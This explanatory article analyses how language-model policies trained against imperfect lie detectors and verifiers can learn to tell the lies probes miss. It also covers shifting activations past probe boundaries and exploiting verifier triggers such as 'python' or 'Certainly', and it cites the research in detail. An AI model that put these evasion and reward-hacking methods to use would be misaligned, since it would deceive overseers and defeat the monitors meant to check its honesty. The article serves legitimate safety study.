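# Training language models on imperfect lie detectors: how policies exploit detection errors, and what limits it

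## Lie detectors, rewards and policy training

A lie detector for a language model is a classifier that scores the model's responses and flags those it classes as deceptive. Developers can use one to monitor a finished model, or to adjust the reward during training in the hope that penalizing lies will stop the model from lying. But no detector catches every lie, and a model that learns to tell the lies the detector misses keeps whatever reward they earn without being penalized. How often that happens depends on the detector's error rates and on the training method.

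### What counts as a lie

Researchers who want to train on tens of thousands of examples need a definition of lying that someone can check. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, call a response deceptive when it directly contradicts earlier context in the conversation, regardless of what the model believes. In one example, the system prompt (the developer's instructions and background facts, placed before the user's question) records that an app recommended age-inappropriate content to underage users on 1 September. The chief financial officer then asks whether anything unusual has happened with the recommendations. Answering "No" is a lie because it contradicts the system prompt.

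Other work does define lies by belief. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie when the model asserts something it believes to be false, and take its belief to be whatever it consistently asserts under no pressure to lie. This separates lying from hallucination, where the model is simply wrong. But beliefs are hard to establish. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise, and that it may instead have come to believe the claim or have learned it as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

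### How a probe detects a lie

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For every token (a word or piece of a word) each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. In the linear case it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

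score = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is the constant and σ is the squeezing function. To fit the probe, researchers run truthful and deceptive responses through the model, record h for each, and adjust w and b until the deceptive responses score high and the truthful ones score low.

Cundy and Gleave's detector is a probe of this kind. It uses the middle-layer activations at the last token of the response. They fitted it on 5% of their dataset, to represent the few examples a developer could afford to have labelled carefully. Such a probe takes almost no compute to run, and it may catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text. Some other detectors use a second language model to judge the transcript, and others classify the pattern of the suspect model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions.

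### Thresholds and error rates

A score becomes a verdict only when someone picks a threshold: responses above it count as flagged. When Cundy and Gleave aimed for a threshold that flags 0.1% of truthful responses, their detector caught about 68% of lies. Aiming for 1% raised that to about 91%. Applied to 1,000 lies and 1,000 truthful responses, those rates give these counts:

| Threshold | Lies flagged | Lies missed | Truthful responses flagged | Truthful responses passed |
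|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 680 | 320 | 1 | 999 |
| Lower | 910 | 90 | 10 | 990 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of lies that the detector flags, here 0.68 and 0.91. The detector misses the rest, so the share of missed lies is 1 minus the TPR. False alarms are truthful responses that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is their share of all truthful responses, here 0.001 and 0.01. Youden's index, J, is the TPR minus the FPR. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Many papers instead report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the TPR and the share of truthful responses not flagged, and equals (1 + J)/2.

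Lowering the threshold catches more lies but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR across all thresholds. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful response, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector can have an excellent AUROC and still do badly at the thresholds developers would want to use. Lies may be rare in practice. If 100 responses in 10,000 are lies, the lower threshold in the table flags 91 lies and 99 truthful responses. If a person has to review every flagged response, developers have a reason to keep the FPR low and accept a lower TPR.

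### From preference labels to a policy

This training is mostly preference learning. A labeller compares two responses to the same prompt and gives a preference label, which marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. A reward model, usually a language model refitted to output a single number, then learns from many such pairs to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones. The standard statistical assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the labeller picks response A over response B with probability exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)), where R is the value of each response to the labeller. If R_A is one point higher than R_B, the labeller picks A about 73% of the time.

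The model in training is the policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training raises the reward of the responses it tends to give. Left at that, the policy may drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers tie it to a reference model, a fixed model that is normally the policy's own starting point. The objective becomes:

reward − β × KL

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give response y to prompt x. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy assigns more probability to responses that the reference model would rarely give. The weight β sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

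For a given reward, the optimal policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(reward/β). If β is 0.1 and one response scores one point more than another, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of their probabilities under π_ref by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Actual training often stops well short of that optimum, but the figure shows roughly how strongly a small β lets the policy favor responses with slightly higher rewards.

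GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is one of two algorithms that recur in the experiments. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the update makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO is "on-policy", meaning that the policy learns from its own current output. If one response in the group is a lie phrased in a way that scores well, the next update makes such phrasing more common, and later groups contain more variations on it.

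DPO (direct preference optimisation) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. It works through a fixed set of pairs, with y⁺ the chosen and y⁻ the rejected response, and minimises

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

DPO raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, with both measured against the reference model. It is off-policy because the pairs exist before training starts. The policy gets no feedback on new phrasings it generates, so it has much less opportunity to find by trial and error what a detector misses.

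### Three places for a detector

Developers can use the detector to help label the training data. In Cundy and Gleave's protocol, SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), flagged responses go to a careful, costly labeller and the rest to a cheap one who can be fooled. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) apply the protocol to larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, and stress that the detector is used only in this step. A policy trained with GRPO therefore never receives the detector's score, only that of a reward model that has learned, imperfectly, from labels the detector influenced. The same approach works with DPO. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, had a model write five answers to each prompt and used a toxicity probe to pick the least toxic as chosen and the most toxic as rejected.

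A more direct use is to make the detector's score part of the reward, so that the probe raises or lowers the reward for every response the policy samples in training. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) did this to reduce hallucinations. A close variant puts the score in the loss function, the quantity that training minimises by calculus. The difference matters for evasion because a reward gives the policy only a score for the whole response, whereas a loss computed through the probe also gives the exact direction in which to shift the activations to lower that score.

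The remaining option is to hold the detector back for testing. It then has no influence on the weights, and the developer runs it on the finished model and investigates or discards a model that fails. Developers can also combine placements. Wehner and Fritz trained against some probes and held out others to see whether those still worked afterwards.

### Frozen copy or live activations

A probe can be applied to activations from the policy being trained or from the original model, whose weights never change. Cundy and Gleave, and later Hollinsworth and colleagues, run the text of each response through the original model and apply the probe there. The score then depends only on the prompt and the words of the response, so training can lower it only by changing what the policy writes. Evasion is still possible, since Cundy and Gleave found that adversarial wording could fool their detector,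 but a person can at least read the evasive text.

If the probe instead takes the policy's own activations, training can also defeat it by shifting those activations to the harmless side of the probe's boundary without changing what the policy writes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when the probe's weights stayed fixed, the activations crossed the boundary and the unwanted behaviour continued. The paper calls such probes "frozen", but only the probe's weights are fixed, and the model that supplies the activations keeps changing. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probe on a frozen copy of the starting model, partly to prevent this.

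The frozen copy has its own drawback because it lacks what the policy has learned since training began. The probe may therefore fail to distinguish a lie about that knowledge from an honest sentence. Al Zami and colleagues use this limitation as a check by also running the transcripts of models fine-tuned to lie through the original model. If the lies stand out only in the fine-tuned model's activations, the signal comes from that model's internal state and not from the text.

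### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. This is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* restates it in probabilities. Suppose you want property A, and most things with property B also have it. If you optimise for B, A will often be no more common than it was to begin with.

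*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a policy can exploit a flawed reward. A model has three possible outputs, which it produces 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 because it partly counts a spurious feature that is strong in the rare output. The reward looks sound on the model's ordinary output, since the better of the two common outputs also scores higher. Yet a policy that maximises the reward will produce only the rare output, raising average reward from 0.55 to 0.64 while lowering average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.40.

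If we add a KL penalty to the same example with β at 0.1, the best policy gives the bad output about 4% of the time, and average acceptability rises to 0.82, higher than where it started. With β at 0.001, the penalty is too weak to matter and acceptability ends at 0.40 again. So a flawed reward can be useful under light optimisation but become harmful as optimisation gets heavier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same pattern in trained reward models, where enough optimisation against an imperfect reward model lowered performance under a stronger one.

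Training against a lie detector is vulnerable to this because a lie that the detector misses gets a higher reward than honesty if labellers prefer it to the truth. The detector's TPR is measured on the lies in a test set, but a policy in training can tell other lies. A lie that goes undetected may be rare in the policy's early output, like the 2% output in the example, but reinforcement learning is good at finding rare outputs with high rewards.

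### How accurate lie detectors are

Detectors now do very well on lies that resemble their training data, at least in larger models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that probes did no better than chance at telling deceptive arguments from honest ones on models of 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion and passed 90% on reasoning models. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on four open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters that had been told to lie about simple facts. The average AUROC was 0.99 with all the available data and access.

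The same probes averaged 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. On one kind, where a model under pressure picks an answer it would not otherwise give, they performed at about chance on two of the models. More training data tended to make this slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie.

Al Zami and colleagues show how easily a detector can pick up on something other than lying. In one dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. A rule that flags every denial of knowledge, without using activations, reaches an AUROC of 0.916 there on Llama-3.3-70B because most of the lies are denials. When they compared lies with identically worded honest denials, the detection directions they had built from role-play did no better than random directions on Llama and Qwen. At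 thresholds that flag 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they tested caught even half of the lies on any of the four models.

Detector accuracy also depends on how the model came to lie. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four detectors on 31 open models that they had prompted to lie, and accuracy was higher for more capable models. They then trained 13 models to conceal a behaviour, and kept only the responses whose written reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief. Median balanced accuracy for the two probes and the question-based detector fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. A language model that judged the written reasoning still scored 0.82, but the selection favoured it, since all of these trained models had learned to state in their reasoning what they were hiding.

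In an influential 2025 result, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. All of these tests used models that had not been trained to evade the detector.

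## The incentive to lie, calculated from a detector's error rates

How much a policy gains from lying depends on how often the detector catches its lies and how much labellers like the lies it misses. With numbers for both, we can calculate when lying benefits the policy.

### The payoffs

Cundy and Gleave assign these payoffs in their SOLiD experiment:

- a lie that the detector misses: +2
- a truthful response: +1
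- a lie that the detector flags: −1

Hollinsworth and colleagues use the same numbers. Both teams label the data with a program instead of hiring people. The program converts the payoffs, which stand in for the opinions of a cheap labeller and a careful one, into preference labels.

Cundy (2025), in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, explains that the cheap labeller might prefer a missed lie to the truth because a deceptive response has fewer constraints, so it can claim to have solved a problem that the model cannot solve. The careful labeller marks down a flagged lie, but such labelling is expensive. Cundy says that checking one coding agent transcript in detail could cost thousands of dollars, so developers would want to use a detector to choose which transcripts to check.

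The argument depends mainly on the order of the three payoffs. Their sizes are a modelling choice, but they affect the break-even point.

### The average lie

Suppose a policy lies without regard to the detector, so that the detector catches its lies at the measured TPR. A share TPR of the lies earns −1 and the rest earn +2:

average payoff of a lie = TPR × (−1) + (1 − TPR) × 2 = 2 − 3·TPR

Telling the truth earns a reward of 1, so lying earns a higher average reward only if 2 − 3·TPR is greater than 1, which means a TPR below 1/3. At a TPR of 0.8, the average reward for lying is −0.4. By this calculation, even a mediocre detector should be enough to make a policy honest.

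The break-even detection rate is the difference in reward between a missed lie and the truth, divided by the difference between a missed lie and a flagged one. If labellers liked missed lies twice as much, at +4, the detector would have to catch 60% of lies before honesty scored as well as lying. If missed lies stayed at +2 but flagged lies scored −5 instead of −1, catching 15% would be enough.

Cundy and Gleave use the average lie to work out what a developer gains from a detector, compared with sending the same number of responses to the careful labeller at random. They take 120,000 responses, half of them lies, and a detector with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.01. The developer needs about 6,000 careful labels to collect the lies that train the detector, and another 48,600 to review what it flags. Spent at random, those 54,600 labels would catch 45.5% of lies and bring the average lie down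 to 0.64. That is already less than the truth earns, so in this case the detector is unnecessary. (The paper prints −0.29 for this figure, but its own formula gives 0.64.)

The detector is worth using when lies are rare. Suppose one response in ten is a lie, and the developer trains a detector with fewer labels, including 300 lies, and gets a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.05. Training and checking together then take 18,000 careful labels. Random checks using the same number of labels would catch only 15% of lies, so the average lie would be worth 1.55 and the policy would have an incentive to lie. (The paper gives 1.475, which leads to the same conclusion.) If the developer instead checks the responses the detector flags, the average lie is still worth −0.4, because that value depends only on the TPR.

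One advantage of random checks is that a policy cannot learn which lies are safe, because nothing about a response predicts whether the developer will check it. A detector gives similar responses similar scores, so its misses are at least partly predictable.

### The chosen lie

A policy that tells only the lies the detector misses earns +2 on each, one point more than the truth earns, at any TPR below 1. Raising the TPR from 0.8 to 0.99 lowers the average reward for a lie from −0.4 to −0.97, but a missed lie still earns +2. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the optimal policy under their own method is still to lie when the detector misses the lie and the cheap labeller likes it. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary of the work on the website of their organisation, FAR.AI, also acknowledges that the method does not remove the incentive to lie.

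A lie chosen to evade the detector scores 3·TPR more than an average lie, so the advantage grows as the detector's TPR rises. It is 2.4 points at a TPR of 0.8 and nearly 3 at 0.99. A sensitive detector heavily penalizes indiscriminate lying, so a policy that already lies has more to gain from learning to lie selectively.

Most policies will fall somewhere between the two. If the detector flags a share q of a policy's lies, those lies earn an average reward of 2 − 3q, which is more than the truth earns when q is below 1/3. The policy can bring q below the measured TPR by changing how it phrases a lie. It can also lie only on prompts where it has a lie the detector will miss, and tell the truth on the others. If those prompts are a share a of the total, its average reward is 1 + a, so occasional lying raises its reward slightly even when the TPR is very high.

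Sampling several responses to a prompt gives the policy more chances to produce a lie that the detector misses. Both teams had the policy write eight responses to each prompt. If all eight were lies, and the detector missed each one independently, the chance of at least one miss would be 1 − TPR⁸. That comes to 95% at a TPR of 0.68, 53% at 0.91 and 8% at 0.99. The real chances are probably lower, because eight versions of the same lie will often get similar scores. Still, the figures suggest that a policy with several attempts may get a lie past the detector much more often at a TPR of 0.91 than at 0.99.

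Cundy and Gleave give an example of how rewording a lie can hide it from a detector. In one of their test prompts, an internal log records that a virtual museum's exhibit on the environmental record of a company called PioneerTech is fabricated. A visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified the company's efforts. The detector gave a plain false "yes" a score above 0.9999, and scored the same lie almost as high in chatty English, in Russian and in rhyme. But a clumsy lie that they wrote by hand, using words common in truthful responses such as "unfortunately", scored only 0.07. A policy they had trained with GRPO answered that the exhibit drew on public reports and needed no independent verification, which scored 0.0006. This was a manual analysis of a single prompt, so it doesn't show how common such lies are.

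Hollinsworth and colleagues have larger-scale evidence that detectors miss some kinds of lie more than others. They collected lies from two Llama models. For most of these lies, the prompt had asked the model to be deceptive, and the detector separated them from truthful responses almost perfectly. The models told the rest without any such instruction, and the detector flagged 9% of these for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% for the 70-billion-parameter one. At those rates, the formula gives the average uninstructed lie a value of 1.73 for the smaller model and 1.94 for the larger. If labellers liked such lies as much as the payoffs assume, a policy would gain by telling them, even with no skill at evading the detector.

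The uninstructed lies were subtle. They misled by omission or euphemism, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response did. Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take the result on these lies as strong evidence that the detector is broken. But a policy in training isn't instructed to lie either, so its lies may resemble these more than the blunt ones that make up most of the test set.

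### False alarms

The calculation so far ignores truthful responses that the detector flags. This is correct under ordinary SOLiD, because the careful labeller reviews a flagged truthful response, recognises it as true and gives it the usual reward of +1, whatever the FPR.

The developer pays for the false alarms instead. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, at a TPR of 0.9, a detector trained on the same kind of data as the policy flagged 0.3% of honest Llama responses. That would mean 180 needless reviews for every 60,000 truthful responses. Detectors trained on MASK, a separate dataset in which models face pressure to lie, flagged between 43% and 67% of honest responses from Qwen models. At 67%, the developer would pay for about 40,000 needless reviews, and the incentive to lie would be the same as at 0.3%.

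SOLiD-Defer does away with these reviews by giving every flagged response −1 at once. In the example with 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful responses, a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.01, it saves all 48,600 reviews. But false alarms now reduce the reward for honesty:

average payoff of the truth = (1 − FPR) × 1 + FPR × (−1) = 1 − 2·FPR

Honesty pays on average if 1 − 2·FPR is greater than 2 − 3·TPR, which rearranges to:

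3·TPR − 2·FPR > 1

This condition can hold even when the detector raises many false alarms. In the worst case Hollinsworth and colleagues tested for SOLiD-Defer on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the TPR was 0.99 and the FPR was roughly 0.5. Honest responses then average a reward of about 0, since half earn +1 and half earn −1, while lies average −0.97, so honesty is ahead by about 0.97. For the Qwen detector that flagged 67% of honest responses at a TPR of 0.9, the margin shrinks to 0.36.

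Review and deferral differ most when the detector is useless. Imagine one that flags half of all responses at random, so that TPR and FPR are both 0.5. With a careful labeller reviewing the flags, half of the lies get caught, the average lie is worth 0.5, and honesty pays. All of the useful work is the labeller's. Under SOLiD-Defer the same detector makes the truth worth 0 and the average lie 0.5, so lying pays. No detector that flags lies and truths at the same rate can satisfy the inequality, because 3·TPR − 2·FPR is then just the TPR, which is never more than 1. (Written with Youden's index, the condition is 2J + TPR > 1.)

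The inequality is about averages, but a policy can be selective about truths as well as lies. Cundy and Gleave consider an extreme case in which the detector catches every lie but also flags many truthful responses. The best policy under SOLiD-Defer would then tell the truth in wording that does not set off the detector. This is harmless in itself, but they worry that false alarms give the model more information about how the detector works, which it could also use to disguise lies. They suggested this might be why one of their SOLiD-Defer policies lied unusually often at a high TPR, though Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see the same increase even when half of honest responses were flagged.

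### From payoffs to labels

Both teams use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the payoffs into preference labels. A missed lie scores one point more than the truth, so the label favours the lie 73% of the time. A flagged lie scores two points less than the truth, so the label favours the lie with probability 1 / (1 + e²), or 12%.

Cundy and Gleave say a flagged lie should be preferred to the truth 5% of the time, and they repeat that figure for how often the labels as a whole should favour lies. But their formula and payoffs give 12% for the flagged lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues report 12% for the same scheme, and *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that the truth beats a detected lie 88% of the time. The error may have come from subtracting the wrong pair of payoffs, since a flagged lie and a missed one differ by three points, which would give 5%.

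SOLiD-Defer adds pairs in which the detector has flagged the truthful response. The label then favours the lie with these probabilities:

| | Detector misses the lie | Detector flags the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Detector passes the truth | 73% | 12% |
| Detector flags the truth | 95% | 50% |

When the detector flags both responses, the label is a coin flip. At a TPR of 0.99 and an FPR of 0.5, this happens in about half of all pairs if flags on the two responses are independent. The labels would favour the lie in about 31% of pairs, compared with 13% if a careful labeller reviewed the flags. They are much noisier but still favour the honest response in most pairs.

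Ordinary SOLiD has its own label noise. The share of labels that favour the lie is 0.73 × (1 − TPR) + 0.12 × TPR, which falls linearly from 73% when the detector catches no lies to 12% when it catches them all. The share crosses 50% at a TPR of about 0.38, slightly above the break-even of 1/3, because averaging probabilities gives a slightly different result from averaging payoffs. A reward model that could not distinguish missed lies from flagged ones would learn to score the truth higher only if the TPR were above 0.38.

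### Finding the missed lies

If the policy lies indiscriminately, honesty is rewarded more than lying at any TPR above about a third. If the policy can pick out the lies that the detector misses, lying is rewarded more at any TPR below 1. Error rates alone do not determine which case applies, because they do not measure whether the policy can find those lies.

Under SOLiD it has to find them through the reward model, which must first learn from the labels what a missed lie looks like. That gets harder as the TPR rises. Cundy and Gleave had 58,500 pairs for preference learning, each with one lie and one truthful response, so the expected counts are easy to work out:

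| TPR | Average payoff of a lie | Missed lies | Missed lies that the label favours | Flagged lies that the label favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | −0.04 | 18,720 | about 13,700 | about 4,700 |
| 0.91 | −0.73 | 5,265 | about 3,800 | about 6,300 |
| 0.99 | −0.97 | 585 | about 430 | about 6,900 |

At a TPR of 0.68, most lies that win their comparison win because the detector missed them. At a TPR of 0.99, nearly all the winning lies were flagged but won by chance, and the reward model would have to distinguish a few hundred informative examples from thousands of chance wins.

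Cundy and Gleave tested how well a reward model can distinguish truthful responses, missed lies and flagged lies. They trained it directly on the payoffs, which is easier than learning from labels. It recognised truthful responses almost perfectly at every TPR. It identified about 70% of missed lies at a TPR of about 0.6, but only about 55% at 0.7, 35% at 0.88, and almost none as the TPR approached 1. Missed lies become rarer as the TPR rises, so the reward model has few examples to learn from and tends to score them low, as if they had been flagged. The incentive for a policy trained on those scores is therefore closer to the average payoff of lying than to the payoff of a lie chosen to evade the detector.

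They doubt that this is the whole explanation, since their policies' honesty changed much more sharply with the TPR than the reward model's recall did. The policy also has to produce lies that get a high reward before training can reinforce them, and the KL penalty can make that less likely. In addition, recall was measured on lies that other models wrote for the dataset. The policy's own lies get a high reward only if they share whatever features the reward model has learned to associate with lies the detector misses.

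## Random errors and errors that a policy can learn to trigger

It is hard to study directly whether a policy finds the lies that a detector misses, because someone has to establish which responses are lies. Researchers who train models on mathematics and code face a similar problem, but they have an answer key. They use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to answers it rejects. Verifiers make mistakes. A test suite may pass a program with a bug, and a string comparison may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". In 2026 several teams trained models on flawed verifiers, often with deliberate errors, and used a better checker to see what the models had learned.

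Their terms run the opposite way from those for lie detectors. A "positive" for a verifier is an answer it accepts, so its false positive is a wrong answer that gets through, which corresponds to a missed lie:

| Verifier | Lie detector |
|---|---|
| Accepts a wrong answer (false positive) | Misses a lie (false negative) |
| Rejects a correct answer (false negative) | Flags a truthful response (false positive) |

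Youden's index (J) is the same whether lies or truthful responses count as positives. A lie detector with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.01 lets through 99% of truthful responses and 20% of lies. As a verifier of honesty, it would have a TPR of 0.99 and an FPR of 0.2. J is 0.79 in both cases.

### Random errors

The simplest case is a verifier whose error rate depends only on whether the answer is correct. It accepts every correct answer with one probability, its true positive rate (TPR), and every wrong answer with another, its false positive rate (FPR). *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out what GRPO does with such a verifier.

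Let p be the share of wrong answers among the policy's answers to a prompt. A correct answer earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each, which leaves the gap between them at TPR − FPR, or J. It then divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, so the gap becomes J/σ. For small training steps, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

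dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. This is a version of the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which types with above-average fitness spread through a population. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because the policy has to sample both kinds of answer to learn which does better. The other appears because the same adjustment to the policy moves a probability of one half much further than a probability near 0 or 1.

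As long as the policy gives some right and some wrong answers, every factor except J is positive, so only the sign of J determines whether the policy gets better or worse. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out, however noisy the verifier. If J is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. The size of J affects only the speed, and Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

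They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. A program ran each solution against unit tests and then flipped the verdict at random, at rates the team had chosen. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, the results were:

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved |
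|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the equation in every row, and the difference between J = 0 and J = −0.1 is large. It is unclear from the trials whether noise affects only the speed of learning, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues take no position on where those runs would have ended.

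Other experiments suggest that models vary a lot in how much random error they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although J was then 0.4 and the equation predicts slower learning, not collapse.

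### Errors with a trigger

A real verifier's errors usually follow a pattern. If it accepts wrong answers that contain a certain word, the policy can learn to use the word. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared such errors with random ones. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract long decimals, using a variant of GRPO with four answers per question. Before training, the models answered 20.6% and 16.2% of the test questions correctly. After 500 steps they scored as follows:

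| Error built into the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

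Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. The two trigger words did far more damage. Models learned to exploit "python" by writing something resembling Python code and making up its output instead of doing the arithmetic. When the trigger was "Certainly", they opened with that word and then mostly did the sum properly, but accuracy stopped rising because the verifier soon accepted every response. When all four answers to a question earn the same reward, none is above average, so GRPO reinforces none of them. The same pattern held for a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

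The starting error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted near misses to accept them only on one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, which lowered the initial error rate, but the trained models ended up worse, especially OLMo. They probably learned from the one-sided error to overshoot or undershoot consistently.

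A trigger has no effect if the policy never produces it. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python", so the verifier's error did not affect it. In another experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers whenever the response length fell within a certain range. This error was hard for most models to exploit, and it only slowed their training.

The trigger also has to be reliable. When "python" worked only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was close to normal. At 80%, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low "conditional advantage", but that quantity depends on which answers are really correct, so it doesn't change with how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that a wrong answer with a trigger that works half the time earns 0.5 on average, while a correct answer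 always earns 1. Once the policy solves more than half of the problems honestly, the trick earns a lower average reward than its ordinary answers.

Policies can also learn to avoid false rejections. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept writing in English but added repetitive words that made the language-identification program misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic. This supports Cundy and Gleave's suggestion that a policy facing many false alarms would learn to tell the truth in wording that the detector accepts.

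### Frequency and conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues looked for quantities that would predict the damage before training. One is how often the trigger already appears in the policy's responses. The other is the trigger's conditional advantage, which measures whether responses with the trigger tend to be more correct or less correct than the policy's other responses to the same question.

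Suppose that a policy gets two of every four answers right. The average true reward in each group is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so a correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and a wrong one has −1. Of 1,000 responses, 100 contain the trigger, and 40 of those are correct. Then:

- initial frequency = 100/1,000 = 0.10
- conditional advantage = (40 × 1 + 60 × (−1))/100 = −0.20
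- product = −0.02

If 60 of the 100 were correct instead, the conditional advantage would be +0.20 and the product +0.02. Rewarding the trigger would then reinforce a habit associated with right answers, which is less harmful than reinforcing one associated with wrong answers, as in the first case.

Gupta and Joshi write that the drop in accuracy follows the product of the two quantities. Egashira and colleagues never multiply them, and four of their own triggers, each a three-word phrase, suggest that the product is only a rough guide:

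| Trigger phrase | Frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 68% |

The most negative product of trigger frequency and conditional advantage occurs with collapse, but the next most negative occurs with the best of the four results. A common trigger with a negative conditional advantage causes collapse because the policy samples it often enough to learn that it is rewarded. If the trigger is rarer, the policy learns to answer correctly first, and the trigger disappears. A positive conditional advantage leads to a plateau at either frequency, because the trigger tends to accompany correct answers and becomes more common as they do.

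"Rare" here means in about 5% of responses, because the team only tested phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. The experiment provides little evidence about a trigger that appears once in 10,000 responses. Calculating the conditional advantage also requires knowing which responses are correct, and for a lie detector that would require carefully labeling the policy's own output.

### What the survey concludes, and a test on real errors

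Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors determines whether learning slows, plateaus or collapses, and the error rate determines how much accuracy is lost in each case. Random errors mostly slow learning, but they can also lower final accuracy if the training budget is fixed or there is a KL penalty. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. In one case they cite, Zhao and colleagues used a language model as the verifier, which tended to accept responses that merely sounded like the start of reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

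The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several of the main results each come from a single training run or pairing of policy and judge.

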